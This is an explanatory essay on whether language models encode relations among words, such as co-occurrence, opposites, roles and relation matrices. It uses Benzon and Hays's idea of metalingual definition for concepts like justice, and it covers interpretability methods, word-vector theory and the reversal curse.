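# Do language models represent relations among words, and could a pattern of such relations be a concept like justice?

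## What does it mean to call a concept a pattern of relations among words?

A language model is a computer program that learns from text by predicting what comes next. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might follow, and training adjusts the program to raise the probability of the one that actually did. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on language models that have had further training. They can define justice and say whether a character in a story received it. If a model is trained only on text, its training data shows it only how words are used with other words. So if it has a concept of justice, the obvious guess is that the concept is some pattern in how words relate.

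In 2024 the literary scholar William Benzon noticed that this guess doesn't specify which pattern of words justice would be. He asked ChatGPT for two stories about justice that did not contain the word, and got one about a blacksmith and one about a crooked merchant. He then asked for a definition and got a sentence about fairness, moral rightness and people's due, with no characters or events. Justice could be the pattern behind the stories or the one behind the definition. Benzon thought the two were plainly different, and suggested informally that they might even be orthogonal, or at right angles to each other. He also wondered about another pattern, used when ChatGPT explained how the stories and the definition were connected.

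### Metalingual definition

Benzon took the idea of a concept as a pattern of words from his teacher David Hays, an early computational linguist. Hays called it metalingual definition, a name that goes back to the linguist Roman Jakobson. In *Linguistics and Poetics*, which dates from 1960, Jakobson (1987) distinguishes six functions of language. One is the metalingual function, speech about the language itself, which people use when they need to check that they share a code. Jakobson imagines a listener who does not know student slang and hears that the sophomore was plucked. The listener asks what "plucked" means and learns that it means "flunked", which in turn means failing an exam. Each answer explains words with other words, without anyone having to point at anything. Jakobson thought that children often use such exchanges to learn their mother tongue.

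Hays (1977), in *Machine Translation and Abstract Terminology*, argued that abstract words can exist because people are able to treat a whole pattern of words as a single unit and name it. Some words link fairly directly to what people see and do, but abstract words (his list includes *sin*, *Sunday*, *pneumonia* and *profit*) connect with perception only in very roundabout ways. He therefore defined an abstract term as "one for which only verbal definition is possible". Researchers today tend to be less strict. The consensus *Glossary in English* describes an abstract concept as one that people understand primarily through language, while also drawing on emotion and introspection.

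Hays's standard example was charity. Benzon retells it in *ChatGPT explores the metalingual definition of some concepts from science* (2024): charity is when someone does something nice for someone without thought of reward. The definition is a very short story with blanks in it. There is a giver, a receiver, an act that does the receiver good, and a restriction on the giver's reasons. Suppose a woman leaves groceries on the doorstep of a neighbour who has lost his job, wants nothing for it and tells no one. The story fills every blank, so it is a story about charity, although the word never came up. Now suppose she does it because the neighbour sits on the committee that will decide on her building permit. The same people and the same groceries are still there, and the charity has gone. It cannot have been in the woman, then, or in the groceries, or even in the act of giving. It was in how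 they all hung together. (In his 2024 post on justice Benzon writes at this point that any story with the pattern is about "justice", which must be a slip for charity.)

Hays made the same point with the words *charitable* and *patronising*. A charitable person, he wrote, acts without hope of reward, while a patronising person acts to obtain deference. Because two definitions may differ in only one quality of one participant in one event, he thought it worthless to analyse abstract words as checklists of features. He also anticipated half of what Benzon later tried on ChatGPT. A novelist can recount a character's generous gifts and what followed from them, and leave the reader to recognise charity or its absence. For a translating machine to do the same as the reader, Hays reasoned, it would need to search its definitions both from *charity* to a pattern that contains *reward* and from *reward*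 back to *charity*.

But *reward* is abstract too. A gold pin or a hundred-dollar bill can be a reward, but not because of the metal or the paper. So the definition of *charity* contains a word that needs its own definition, the words in that definition need theirs, and so on. In *Exploring metalingual definition with ChatGPT* (2023), Benzon followed such a chain from *nation* through *culture*, *beliefs*, *evidence* and *observation*, and eventually reached *groups*. ChatGPT defined groups as collections of individuals, and a collection as a grouping of objects. Definitions in a finite vocabulary must eventually become circular like this, unless they end in words that people understand in some other way.

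The first definition in the chain also fits Hays's theory poorly. ChatGPT defined a nation as a group of people with common ties and a sense of shared identity, which is not a story. Benzon answers that a definition need not be a story, as long as a pattern of words defines the term. He leaves open whether enough unpacking would eventually turn up stories underneath. This is a significant concession, because if any pattern of words can define a term, the theory no longer explains what a definition and a story have in common, which is what we want to know about justice.

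Brian Phillips, a student of Hays, wrote such a pattern for a computer. His *A Model for Knowledge and Its Application to Discourse Analysis* (1979) stores knowledge as a network of nodes joined by labelled links, and defines tragedy as a plot in which someone does a good act that results in his death. A link labelled *cause* joins the node for the good act to the node for the death. As Benzon explains in *Does ChatGPT know what a tragedy is*, extra links specify that the person who does the good act is the person who dies, as the word "his" does in the English definition. Without them, a rescue that caused a bystander to drown would count as a tragedy. A separate *metalingual* link connects the word *tragedy* to the whole plot. Phillips tried the system on simple newspaper stories, only some of which were tragedies by his definition, and according to Benzon it worked.

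### Four things that "relation" can mean

Phillips had to choose the links in his network, and he chose five families of them. Nobody makes that choice for a language model. When someone says that a model captures the relations among words, they could mean at least four different things by "relations".

Words can be related by occurring together, as *judge* and *verdict* do in the same passages far more often than chance would predict. Counting words is enough to show this, but it ignores their order, so it can't distinguish "the merchant cheated the girl" from "the girl cheated the merchant."

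A lexical relation holds between two words because of what they mean, regardless of the passage they appear in. For example, *unjust* is the opposite of *just*. Which words occur together is a poor guide to lexical relations, because a word's opposites appear with much the same words as its synonyms do.

A role structure is a pattern of who does what to whom, with open slots that different characters and acts can fill. Hays illustrated roles with an example from the linguist Charles Fillmore. The key is the instrument in both "The janitor opened the door with a key" and "The key opened the door", although it is the grammatical subject only in the second.

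Finally, an inferential link lets a reader infer one statement from another. For example, if her gift was charity, she did not give it to get a reward. Someone who accepts the first statement but denies the second has misunderstood a word.

Charity, as Hays describes it, requires roles and inferences, so it can't consist only of counts of which words occur together. These distinctions also make Benzon's puzzle more specific. A story conveys its concept mostly through who does what to whom, while a one-sentence definition that uses words like "fairness", "right" and "wrong" seems to rely more on lexical relations and inferential links. A model that handles both well might represent them separately, or it might have a representation that both use. Either could produce fluent stories and definitions, so we have to examine the model's internal representations to find out which is true.

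### Inside a language model

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the standard account of what happens next in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. The model looks up each token in a table and finds a list of numbers, typically some thousands long. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer keeps what it receives and adds to it:

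new list = old list + what attention adds + what the feed-forward network adds

Attention brings in information from other words through many attention heads working in parallel. Each head scores the tokens so far for their relevance to the current one and copies information from those with high scores. In "The merchant cheated the girl, so the magistrate made him repay her", a head working at *her* could copy information from *girl*. The feed-forward network then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's list into probabilities for the next token. During training on next-token prediction, a procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and slightly changes the model's internal settings to make that token more probable.

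An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Nobody decides beforehand what the numbers represent. If the model has encoded that the magistrate took the girl's side, its activations should contain some trace of this, and researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, have developed tools for finding it.

### A toy model with two numbers

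This example uses an imaginary model whose activations are only two numbers long, so we can plot them on graph paper. The tools work the same way on thousands of numbers. Four short texts produce these invented activations.

| Text | Activation at the last token |
|---|---|
| Story: a cheated customer gets her money back | (3, 1) |
| Story: a cheated customer gets nothing | (1, 1) |
| Definition of justice | (1, 4) |
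| Definition of injustice | (0, 3) |

A direction is a line through the space of activations along which some property of the text increases or decreases. To get from the unfair story to the fair one, the activation has to move by (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0), straight to the right. To get from injustice to justice in the definitions, it has to move by (1, 4) − (0, 3) = (1, 1), diagonally upwards. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. One multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the results, and divides by the lengths of both directions:

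(2 × 1 + 0 × 1) / (2 × √2) ≈ 0.71

A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means right angles and −1 means opposite. Benzon was speaking loosely when he called his patterns orthogonal, but here the word has an exact sense, and in this toy model he would be wrong. Real models call for some care with the scale. Between directions in a plane, a cosine of 0.2 is close to nothing. In a space of four thousand dimensions, two directions picked at random typically differ from a right angle by a cosine of only about 0.016, so 0.2 would be hard to put down to accident. (That figure supposes that activations spread out evenly on all sides. They usually do not, which makes chance agreement more common.)

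A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from the activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. A probe trained on the two stories might learn the rule "fair if the first number is above 2", which classifies both correctly. Applied to the definitions, the same rule wrongly classifies both as unfair, though it still gives justice a higher score than injustice. The direction defined by the weights has largely carried over even though the threshold has not, and the probe's error rate alone would not show this.

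Probes only read activations, whereas steering changes them. Researchers add a direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether its output changes as predicted. Adding (2, 0) to the unfair story moves it from (1, 1) to (3, 1), so the model should continue as if the customer had got her money back. Ablation removes information instead. Setting the first number to zero throughout puts both stories at (0, 1), and any later step that used this number to tell them apart will go wrong. Researchers also ablate whole components, such as attention heads. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes a related method, *activation patching*, in which researchers run the model on an altered text, replace the activations at one layer with those the original text produced, and check whether the original answer comes back. If it does, that layer matters to the answer.

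Unlike these methods, a sparse autoencoder does not need someone to say in advance what to look for. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large learned list. The list needs more features than the activation has numbers because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, models can store more properties than they have neurons by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. For the toy model, the list might hold (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The fair story is then twice (1, 0) plus once (1, 1), and the definition of justice is three times (0, 1) plus once (1, 1). The unfair story is just (1, 1), so a researcher who had looked only at the first two texts might well misname (1, 1) the justice feature. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most, and the name is a guess. *Why Linear Interpretability Works*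 (2026) also cites evaluations in which sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simple linear methods at probing tasks.

Representational similarity analysis compares the distances between activations and ignores their directions. Researchers take a set of items, such as justice, charity and theft, and measure how far apart the activations for each pair are when the items appear in stories. They then do the same with definitions and check whether the two sets of distances agree. The result can differ from that of cosine similarity. Suppose the activations for definitions were an exact copy of those for stories, rotated so that every direction was at right angles to its original. The cosine similarity between each activation and its copy would be zero, but the distances within each set would be the same, so representational similarity analysis would find a perfect match. Whether stories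 and definitions share a pattern therefore depends on which measure is used.

### Present is not the same as used

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. A probe can also score well by memorising the label for each word. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the control tasks that researchers use to guard against this, in which they train the probe on words with random labels. A probe that learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones reveals little about the model.

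A sound probe can find information that makes no difference to a model's output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny models on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where the right closing bracket depends on the most recent unclosed opening bracket. A probe could read from the activations how deeply nested each position was. On harder versions of the task, its readings correlated with the true depth at about 0.67. When the researchers removed the directions in the activations that carried depth, accuracy did not drop. When they instead stopped the model from attending to the matching opening bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by about 97 percentage points. Blocking a random connection lowered it by about one point. The depth information may still have some use, since further tests suggested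 that it helps the model determine where to attend. These models had only two layers with one attention head each, and the researchers say that nobody has tested whether the same result holds in larger models trained on this task.

Studies of full-sized language models support the same conclusion, though. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examined the lexical relation between a broader concept and a narrower one beneath it. Linear methods could recover the relation in all four models, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, editing the directions often had little effect on which word the model predicted. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements into sparse-autoencoder features. Ablating the features that aligned best with the probe seldom flipped the model's behaviour. Ablating features chosen for both alignment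 and how active they were flipped it 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often.

A model can also use information that a probe has trouble reading. In an image model that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found activations in the middle layers that influenced the model's answer, although a linear probe could barely read the count from them. A failed probe for justice would therefore not prove that a model has no such concept.

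## Why would predicting the next word teach a model how words are related?

Training a model on next-token prediction adjusts it to make the token that came next more probable, without any explicit reference to how words are related. It can still leave a trace of those relations because of how it penalises predictions. The penalty for each token, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose that in a large collection of text, "The judge's ruling was" continues with *fair* 70% of the time and with *harsh* the other 30%. A model that gives the two words exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. An even split raises the loss to 0.69, and giving *fair* 90% raises it to 0.76. The lowest possible average loss is 0.61, so training pushes the model towards the proportions in the text.

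The model can't do this by storing proportions for every context, since it will meet most contexts for the first time. Instead it computes one vector (a list of numbers) for the context, which is its activation after the last layer, and keeps another vector of the same length for each word in its vocabulary. To score a word, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results:

score of a word = context vector · word vector

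The model then turns the scores into probabilities, with higher scores giving higher probabilities. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains that each training step pulls the vector of the word that actually came next towards the context vector and pushes the vectors of all other words away from it. *Fair* and *just* can both follow "The judge's ruling was" and "It seems only". Training therefore pulls their vectors in much the same directions, and they end up close together even if no sentence contains both.

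A vector also has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has words. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, put typical vocabularies at around 50,000 to 100,000 entries, whereas vectors are usually a few thousand numbers long. So the model can't give every word its own independent score in every context. It has to use the same directions for many words, and the most useful directions capture a difference in context that many words share.

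The distributional hypothesis, which goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris in 1954, is the idea that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. Using it to explain word vectors takes two steps, from contexts to vectors and from contexts to meanings, and mathematics can only help with the first. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves that the distance between two words' vectors tracks how much their contexts differ. The proof assumes that the model's predictions are accurate, that its scores are products of vectors as above, and that the context vectors vary, by a bounded amount, in every direction in which word vectors differ.

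The theorem leaves some slack, which depends on the model's average prediction error and on the frequency of the rarer word:

slack = √(prediction error / word frequency)

Wang measures the difference between contexts on a scale from 0 to 1. For a word that makes up one token in 10,000, an average error of 0.0001 gives a slack of 1, the whole scale. The theorem is therefore informative about common words but hardly at all about rare ones, as Wang acknowledges.

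### A table of word pairs

An older kind of model learned only from pairs of neighbouring words, so we can work through what it learns by hand. Take 10,000 short windows of text. *Judge* appears in 100 of them, *fair* in 200, and both in 20. If the words had nothing to do with each other, *judge* would turn up in 1% of the 200 windows that contain *fair*, which is 2 windows. The real number is ten times as high. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the logarithm of this ratio:

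PMI(judge, fair) = log₂ (0.002 / (0.01 × 0.02)) = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits

A PMI of zero means two words occur together as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they occur together less often than that. Calculating PMI for every pair of words gives an enormous table with one row per word. The row for *magistrate* would look a lot like the row for *judge*.

Word2vec, a program from 2013, learns word vectors without building this table. It learns to tell real pairs of neighbouring words from fake pairs, in which it has picked the second word at random. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that it reconstructs the table anyway. Suppose that word2vec sees five fake pairs for every real one. *Judge* and *fair* form 20 real pairs, and chance produces 5 × 2 = 10 fake ones, so the odds that any such pair is real are 2 to 1. Word2vec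 calculates these odds as the number *e* raised to the product of the two words' vectors. The best value for the product is therefore the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. With *k* fake pairs for every real one, the general result is:

word vector · context vector = PMI − log *k*

In natural logarithms, the 3.32 bits become 2.30, and subtracting log 5, which is 1.61, again leaves 0.69. Word2vec is said to factorise the table implicitly because it finds two smaller tables, one of word vectors and one of context vectors, whose products reproduce the entries of the large one, shifted by a constant.

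The proof assumes that the vectors are long enough to fit every entry in the table independently. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, point out that this is never true in practice. Levy and Goldberg's own experiments used a vocabulary of 189,533 words and vectors of at most 1,000 numbers. Real word vectors must therefore hold a compressed version of the table, and for a decade nobody knew which one. Karkada, Simon and colleagues found the answer for a close approximation of word2vec, which learns the strongest patterns in how word pairs' co-occurrence departs from chance, one after another, until it has used all its dimensions. When they trained it on Wikipedia, each of the strongest patterns corresponded to a recognisable topic. Their proof requires a simplified loss, very small starting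 values and a weighting that treats all word pairs alike, but the resulting vectors closely resembled those of ordinary word2vec.

Word vectors also capture analogies. If one takes the vector for *king*, subtracts *man* and adds *woman*, the nearest word is often *queen*. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains this by treating each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and assuming that each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others. Suppose that being feminine makes a word four times as likely to appear near *her*. Then the ratio of actual to chance appearances near *her* is four times as high for *queen* as for *king*, and four times as high for *woman* as for *man*. Taking logarithms turns this factor of four into a difference of 2 bits in the PMI table for both pairs.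 The size of the difference varies from neighbour to neighbour, but it is always the same for both pairs, so the whole row for *queen* differs from the row for *king* just as the row for *woman* differs from the row for *man*.

Real attributes aren't independent, since people write things about queens that follow from neither royalty nor femininity, but the result holds despite considerable noise. It holds even when the pairs that make up the analogy, such as *king* with *queen*, are removed. Allen and Hospedales had earlier proved, in *Analogies Explained* (2019), that analogies follow when vectors factorise PMI, with explicit terms for the error. In either account, a lexical relation such as the one between *fair* and *unfair* could become a direction without anyone training the model on that relation.

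### From pairs to whole contexts

Word2vec ignores word order, while a language model predicts each word from everything before it. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extend the factorisation result to language models. They build a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. They enter 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training data and 0 otherwise, then subtract each column's average. At the end of training, the word vectors and context vectors approximately factorise this table. The result depends only on whether a word ever follows a context, not on how often.

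One of their datasets consists of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", followed by the name of a suitable organism. The strongest pattern in its table separates animals from plants, and the next separates mammals from other animals. Nobody labelled these categories, which emerge because words such as "dog" and "wolf" complete the same sentences. A small transformer learned to tell animals from plants within 20 passes through the data, and picked up finer distinctions, such as living in water, between passes 40 and 200. In more natural text, most single patterns had no clear meaning, but combinations of five to seven of them picked out groups such as past-tense verbs and proper names. A concept might likewise be spread over several directions that have no clear meaning individually.

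The theory makes strong assumptions. It treats context vectors as free to take any value, but a real transformer has to compute them from the text. It also assumes that training continues to its mathematical limit and that the model has vectors at least as long as the vocabulary, which real models don't have. The proof that broad distinctions come first also replaces the usual loss with squared error. But the theory predicts semantic structure even when the model has as many dimensions as it could need, so a shortage of dimensions can't be the only reason for that structure.

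A harder problem is that long contexts almost never repeat. "The merchant cheated the girl, so the magistrate made him repay her" may occur only once in a model's training data, with only one next word. If most contexts are like this, they rarely share enough next words for the table to show which are alike. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, observe that, oddly, existing theory predicts that contexts with different next words should all end up equally far apart, however similar their meanings.

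They tested this by training transformers on toy languages. In the simplest one, each of 800 inputs consisted of an arbitrary number, a shade such as dark red, and a variant of a shape such as small circle. The correct next token was a single label, such as RED_CIRCLE. As labels, RED_CIRCLE and RED_SQUARE are no more closely related than RED_CIRCLE and BLUE_STAR. Early in training, the models nevertheless gave similar activations to inputs that shared a colour or a shape. With enough capacity and much more training, this structure faded and the activations moved towards equal spacing, as the theory predicts. The early resemblance between red circles and red squares couldn't have come from the labels, so it must have come from what the inputs had in common and from the gradual way training fits them. Perhaps full-sized models keep their semantic structure partly because their training stops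 long before this point, but experiments on toy languages can't establish whether that is true.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact shape that the word vectors for a group of words should take. How often two months occur together, compared with chance, depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. If it depends only on that, and the vectors are long enough, the vectors for the months must form a loop that looks like a circle when projected onto its two main directions. Years don't wrap around, so their vectors must form an open curve. The proof covers only word2vec-like models, but the activations of a large language model also had the predicted shapes.

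The researchers then deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from a table of Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. How often each month occurs with seasonal words such as *ski* and *beach* is enough to determine its position. So word vectors can capture how two words are related even if the words never occur together. Similarly, a story like Benzon's, about cheating and repayment, could still help to place *justice* even if it never uses the word, provided that the story's own words occur near *justice* elsewhere. The comparison is loose, though, because moral words have no order as regular as that of the months.

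Measurements of real language models agree with the general picture. Papadimitriou and Prince compared distances between word vectors in Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B with people's ratings of how similar the words are. The match came close to its final level within the first 10,000 training steps. The vectors reflected similarity, as between *judge* and *magistrate*, much more than mere relatedness, as between *judge* and *courtroom*. In another study, He and colleagues trained probes to detect 35 categories of words, such as nouns for animals, from the word vectors of a smaller Pythia model. The probes' median accuracy rose from chance (50%) to 87%, and they could detect all 35 categories before the model had completed 1% of its training.

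He and colleagues also found that a model can encode a relation before it can use it to choose words. By training step 512 of Pythia 6.9B, a probe could predict almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb form was still at chance. The model also has to learn its word vectors, which at that stage didn't line up with the information in the activations.

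### Opposites

Opposites, like synonyms, appear near many of the same words, so in a table of word pairs the row for *just* resembles the row for *unjust* as well as the row for *fair*. Wang's theorem similarly implies that a model that predicts perfectly must give identical vectors to two words that occur in identical contexts, whatever they mean.

But opposites such as *just* and *unjust* have identical contexts only if one ignores most of the text. Suppose a story runs "The merchant kept the girl's money and the magistrate laughed at her. The outcome was", and the next word is *unjust*. A model that can't tell the opposites apart might give them equal probabilities. If it keeps track of who did what to whom, it can move nearly all the probability of *just* to *unjust*, which nearly doubles the probability of the correct word and lowers the loss by almost one bit. Separating the two words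 doesn't help after "The philosopher asked whether the war was", because the earlier text doesn't favour either one.

Next-token prediction therefore rewards a model for distinguishing opposites wherever the preceding text gives some evidence of which one is coming. For *just* and *unjust*, that evidence is often who did what to whom, so next-token prediction also rewards learning these roles. The reward is small, one bit on an occasional token, and doesn't guarantee that models learn the difference, so only probing can show whether they have.

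### Facts that work in one direction

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that language models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not complete "B is" with A, a failure they called the reversal curse. They used invented people to make sure that the models had not already read the answers. For example, after a model had learned from its training data that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey through Time*, they tested whether it could name the director when given the title.

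Later models still have this problem. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, repeated the test on Berglund's celebrities and three other sets of invented facts. Their training data included many facts in both orders, to show the models that the relations could be reversed. Models trained by ordinary next-token prediction still scored close to 0% when tested on the reverse of facts that appeared in only one order.

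The usual explanation is that a model reading from left to right practises only one of the two predictions. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from a context that contains A, but not predicting A from B. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025), however, argues that the training objective has no built-in direction, and cites experiments in which models trained on completely reversed text learned about as well as ordinary ones. Both can be right, because reversing all the text would presumably swap the direction in which a model can recall each fact.

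Giving models the missing practice helps, as we would expect if its absence caused the problem. Coda-Forno and colleagues tried two ways of providing this practice. BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, learned to fill in hidden words. Gemma 3 4B, which reads from left to right, saw each sentence twice, first with gaps and then complete, so that it had to predict the missing name after reading what followed it. On the celebrity facts, BERT answered 86.4% of the reversed questions correctly and Gemma 45.0%. When the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asked for, accuracy fell back to 0%.

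Neither model seems to have represented the two sentences as a single fact. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and in Gemma a linear probe couldn't tell whether a step between activations led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored two separate entries, though they can't rule out a more complicated, nonlinear connection between them. Changing the training data can also help, even if the objective stays the same. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a special data recipe to raise a one-billion-parameter model's score on reversal tasks from nearly zero to 50%. They also proved that with this recipe even a one-layer transformer can overcome the curse.

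To search its definitions in both directions, as Hays proposed, a model needs practice in both. Reading "Justice is giving people their due" trains it only to get from the word to the definition. This may not matter much for a common word like *justice*, because people also write sentences that put the description first. The reversal curse also concerns facts learned in training. Models are much more flexible with information in their prompt, as Coda-Forno and colleagues note, so a model that can't get from a learned definition back to its word may still be able to when the definition is in the prompt.

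## In what form does a model hold the relations between words?

In word vectors, a relation can be a fixed step, such as the one that leads from *king* to *queen* and from *man* to *woman*. A fixed step can't represent every relation. *Just* and *unjust* are opposites of each other, but if adding a step to *just* leads to *unjust*, adding it again leads further away instead of back to *just*.

Multiplication solves this problem. Suppose a model represents *just* as (2, 1), *unjust* as (2, −1), *hot* as (5, 1) and *cold* as (5, −1), where the first number is the topic and the second is the side. Multiplying the second number by −1 then turns every word into its opposite. A matrix is a table of multipliers that can perform this kind of operation by making each new number a weighted sum of the old ones. Around 2000, Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed representing relations as matrices,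 a method they called linear relational embedding.

### One matrix for each relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such matrices in language models, which nobody had designed to contain them. They split each fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as *Miles Davis*, *plays the instrument* and *trumpet*. The subject vector s is the model's activation at the last token of "Miles Davis", at a layer partway through the model. The object vector o is the activation at the last layer, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many layers of complicated computation lie between the two. The hypothesis is that, for any one relation, a single matrix W and a single offset b can stand in for all of it:

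o ≈ Ws + b

The same W and b have to work for every musician. Another relation, such as a person's native language, has its own W and b.

Hernandez and colleagues calculated W from the model's derivatives, which measure how much an output changes when an input changes slightly, rather than training it to give the right answers. Suppose s and o are single numbers and the model turns an s of 2 into an o of 5. If raising s to 2.01 raises o to 5.03, then the slope W is 3, and b is 5 − 3 × 2 = −1. The approximation predicts that an s of 4 will give an o of 11, which we can check against the model. In GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter model used for most of the experiments, s and o each contain 4,096 numbers, so W has nearly 17 million entries, one for the effect of each number in s on each number in o. The researchers averaged W and b over eight examples of each relation. Because the slopes came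 out too shallow, they also multiplied W by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J.

They tested the result in two ways. *Faithfulness* is how often the approximation predicts the same first token as the full model when given a new subject. *Causality* measures whether running the approximation backwards can change the model's answer. To get GPT-J to answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they took the object vector for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and worked out what change to the subject would produce it:

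change in s = W⁻¹ (o for Cat Stevens − o for Miles Davis)

The edit succeeds if adding this change to s makes "guitar" the model's top prediction. In practice, the edits used an approximate inverse that ignores directions that barely affect W's output, because a full inverse would magnify the noise in them. Averaged over relations, edits succeeded 81% of the time in GPT-J, while faithfulness averaged 59%.

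The tests covered 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, including companies' headquarters, the colours of fruit, past tenses and the opposites of adjectives. The approximation was faithful for most subjects in 48% of the relations. It agreed with GPT-J on about 93% of superlatives and 84% of capital cities. But no linear method exceeded 6% on companies' chief executives, even though GPT-J could name them for 69 companies. Most of the other bad failures also involved relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that there may be too many such names for a model to encode linearly at a single layer, and concluded that GPT-J retrieves these facts in some more complicated way.

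The matrix was necessary because an offset alone, the fixed step in the *king* and *queen* analogy, was much less faithful. A matrix applied to the subject's word vector before the model had processed it was also much less faithful, apparently because the early layers add information about the subject that later layers can then read. For the sports that athletes play, the approximation worked when s came from layers 7 to 17 but failed when s came from later layers, perhaps because those layers discard information about the subject to make room for information about the next token.

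The approximation can also recover a true answer that the model doesn't give. The researchers put a false statement into a prompt twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and had GPT-J complete a third copy. GPT-J gave the true answer 2% of the time. Applying the approximation to the activation at the statement's subject, such as "England", gave the true answer 54% of the time.

### Relations or properties?

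A matrix that turns capital cities into countries might represent the relation *is the capital of*, or it might just pick out whichever country is associated with a word. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested this by applying the matrix for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. If each matrix represented a specific relation, it should fail on the subjects of the others.

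Many of the maps also worked on relations other than their own. The maps for the gender that people associate with occupations, university degrees and character traits were interchangeable, with an accuracy of around 0.65 in every combination. The occupation map did better on character traits than the character-trait map did. Maps whose answers were countries formed another group, and the map for opposites of adjectives also worked on nouns. Some of the overlap had nothing to do with meaning. The map from a word to its first letter did well on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

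Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as gender or country, and don't represent specific relations. Such a map can connect both *Paris* and *croissant* with France without recording that one is its capital and the other something people eat there. Their conclusion also explains why the maps are so redundant. The 47 matrices for GPT-J have about 788 million entries, but a shared structure that the researchers trained gave more accurate answers with fewer than a million. This structure could produce a map for a relation missing from its training data only if that data included a very similar relation. Arithmetic was an exception. After training on operations such as adding 6 or multiplying by 9, the maps it produced for new operations were right 96% of the time. Ordinary relations may not form an orderly family as relations between numbers do, but 79 relations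 are too few to tell.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, offer an account of why models might store facts in this way. In their theory, the vector for a subject is a sum of vectors for its attributes. The vector for France, for example, would contain Paris, the euro and the French language, all added together. When a question asks for the currency, a small component in the feed-forward network selects the euro and suppresses the rest. They prove that a one-layer transformer can store facts like this using surprisingly short vectors:

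vector length = 6 × number of relations × log₂ (number of subjects) + 1

Doubling the number of subjects adds only six numbers per relation. If the subject vectors are random and fixed, the rest of the model has to store the facts instead, and its size must grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

The researchers trained small transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. Models that could adjust their subject vectors memorised all the facts with vectors of 128 numbers, whereas models with fixed random vectors needed 512. They then froze a trained model, invented new facts, and wrote subject vectors that encoded them as sums. The frozen model answered many questions about the new facts, so it had learned how to select an attribute, and not just a list of facts. The errors of models with too few dimensions also fit the theory. When the vectors had 24 to 48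 numbers, about four in five errors were another attribute of the right subject, as if a model had given Paris as the currency of France. Random guessing would produce that kind of error 0.37% of the time.

In real language models, Ravfogel and colleagues could show only that the attributes are linearly readable. They trained probes on five models to predict facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages from the subject's activation. For companies, the probe at each model's best layer picked the answer's first token from the entire vocabulary 47% to 59% of the time. This may not conflict with the failure of Hernandez and colleagues on companies, because the methods differ. Hernandez and colleagues estimated W from derivatives at eight examples, while Ravfogel and colleagues trained their probes on hundreds of examples per relation. The map of Hernandez and colleagues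 also had to reproduce the model's last activation, while the probes directly predicted the output vector of the answer's first token and only had to get its direction right, not its length.

Some of the earlier failures may therefore have come from how the researchers estimated W rather than from the model. But the figure for companies averages over relations such as industry and headquarters, so it doesn't establish that a model encodes the relation between a company and its chief executive linearly. A trained probe is also weaker evidence than a matrix of derivatives, which describes the model's own computation near the examples. Ravfogel and colleagues did test whether models use the linear encoding, but only in their toy transformers.

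### Which relations are linear

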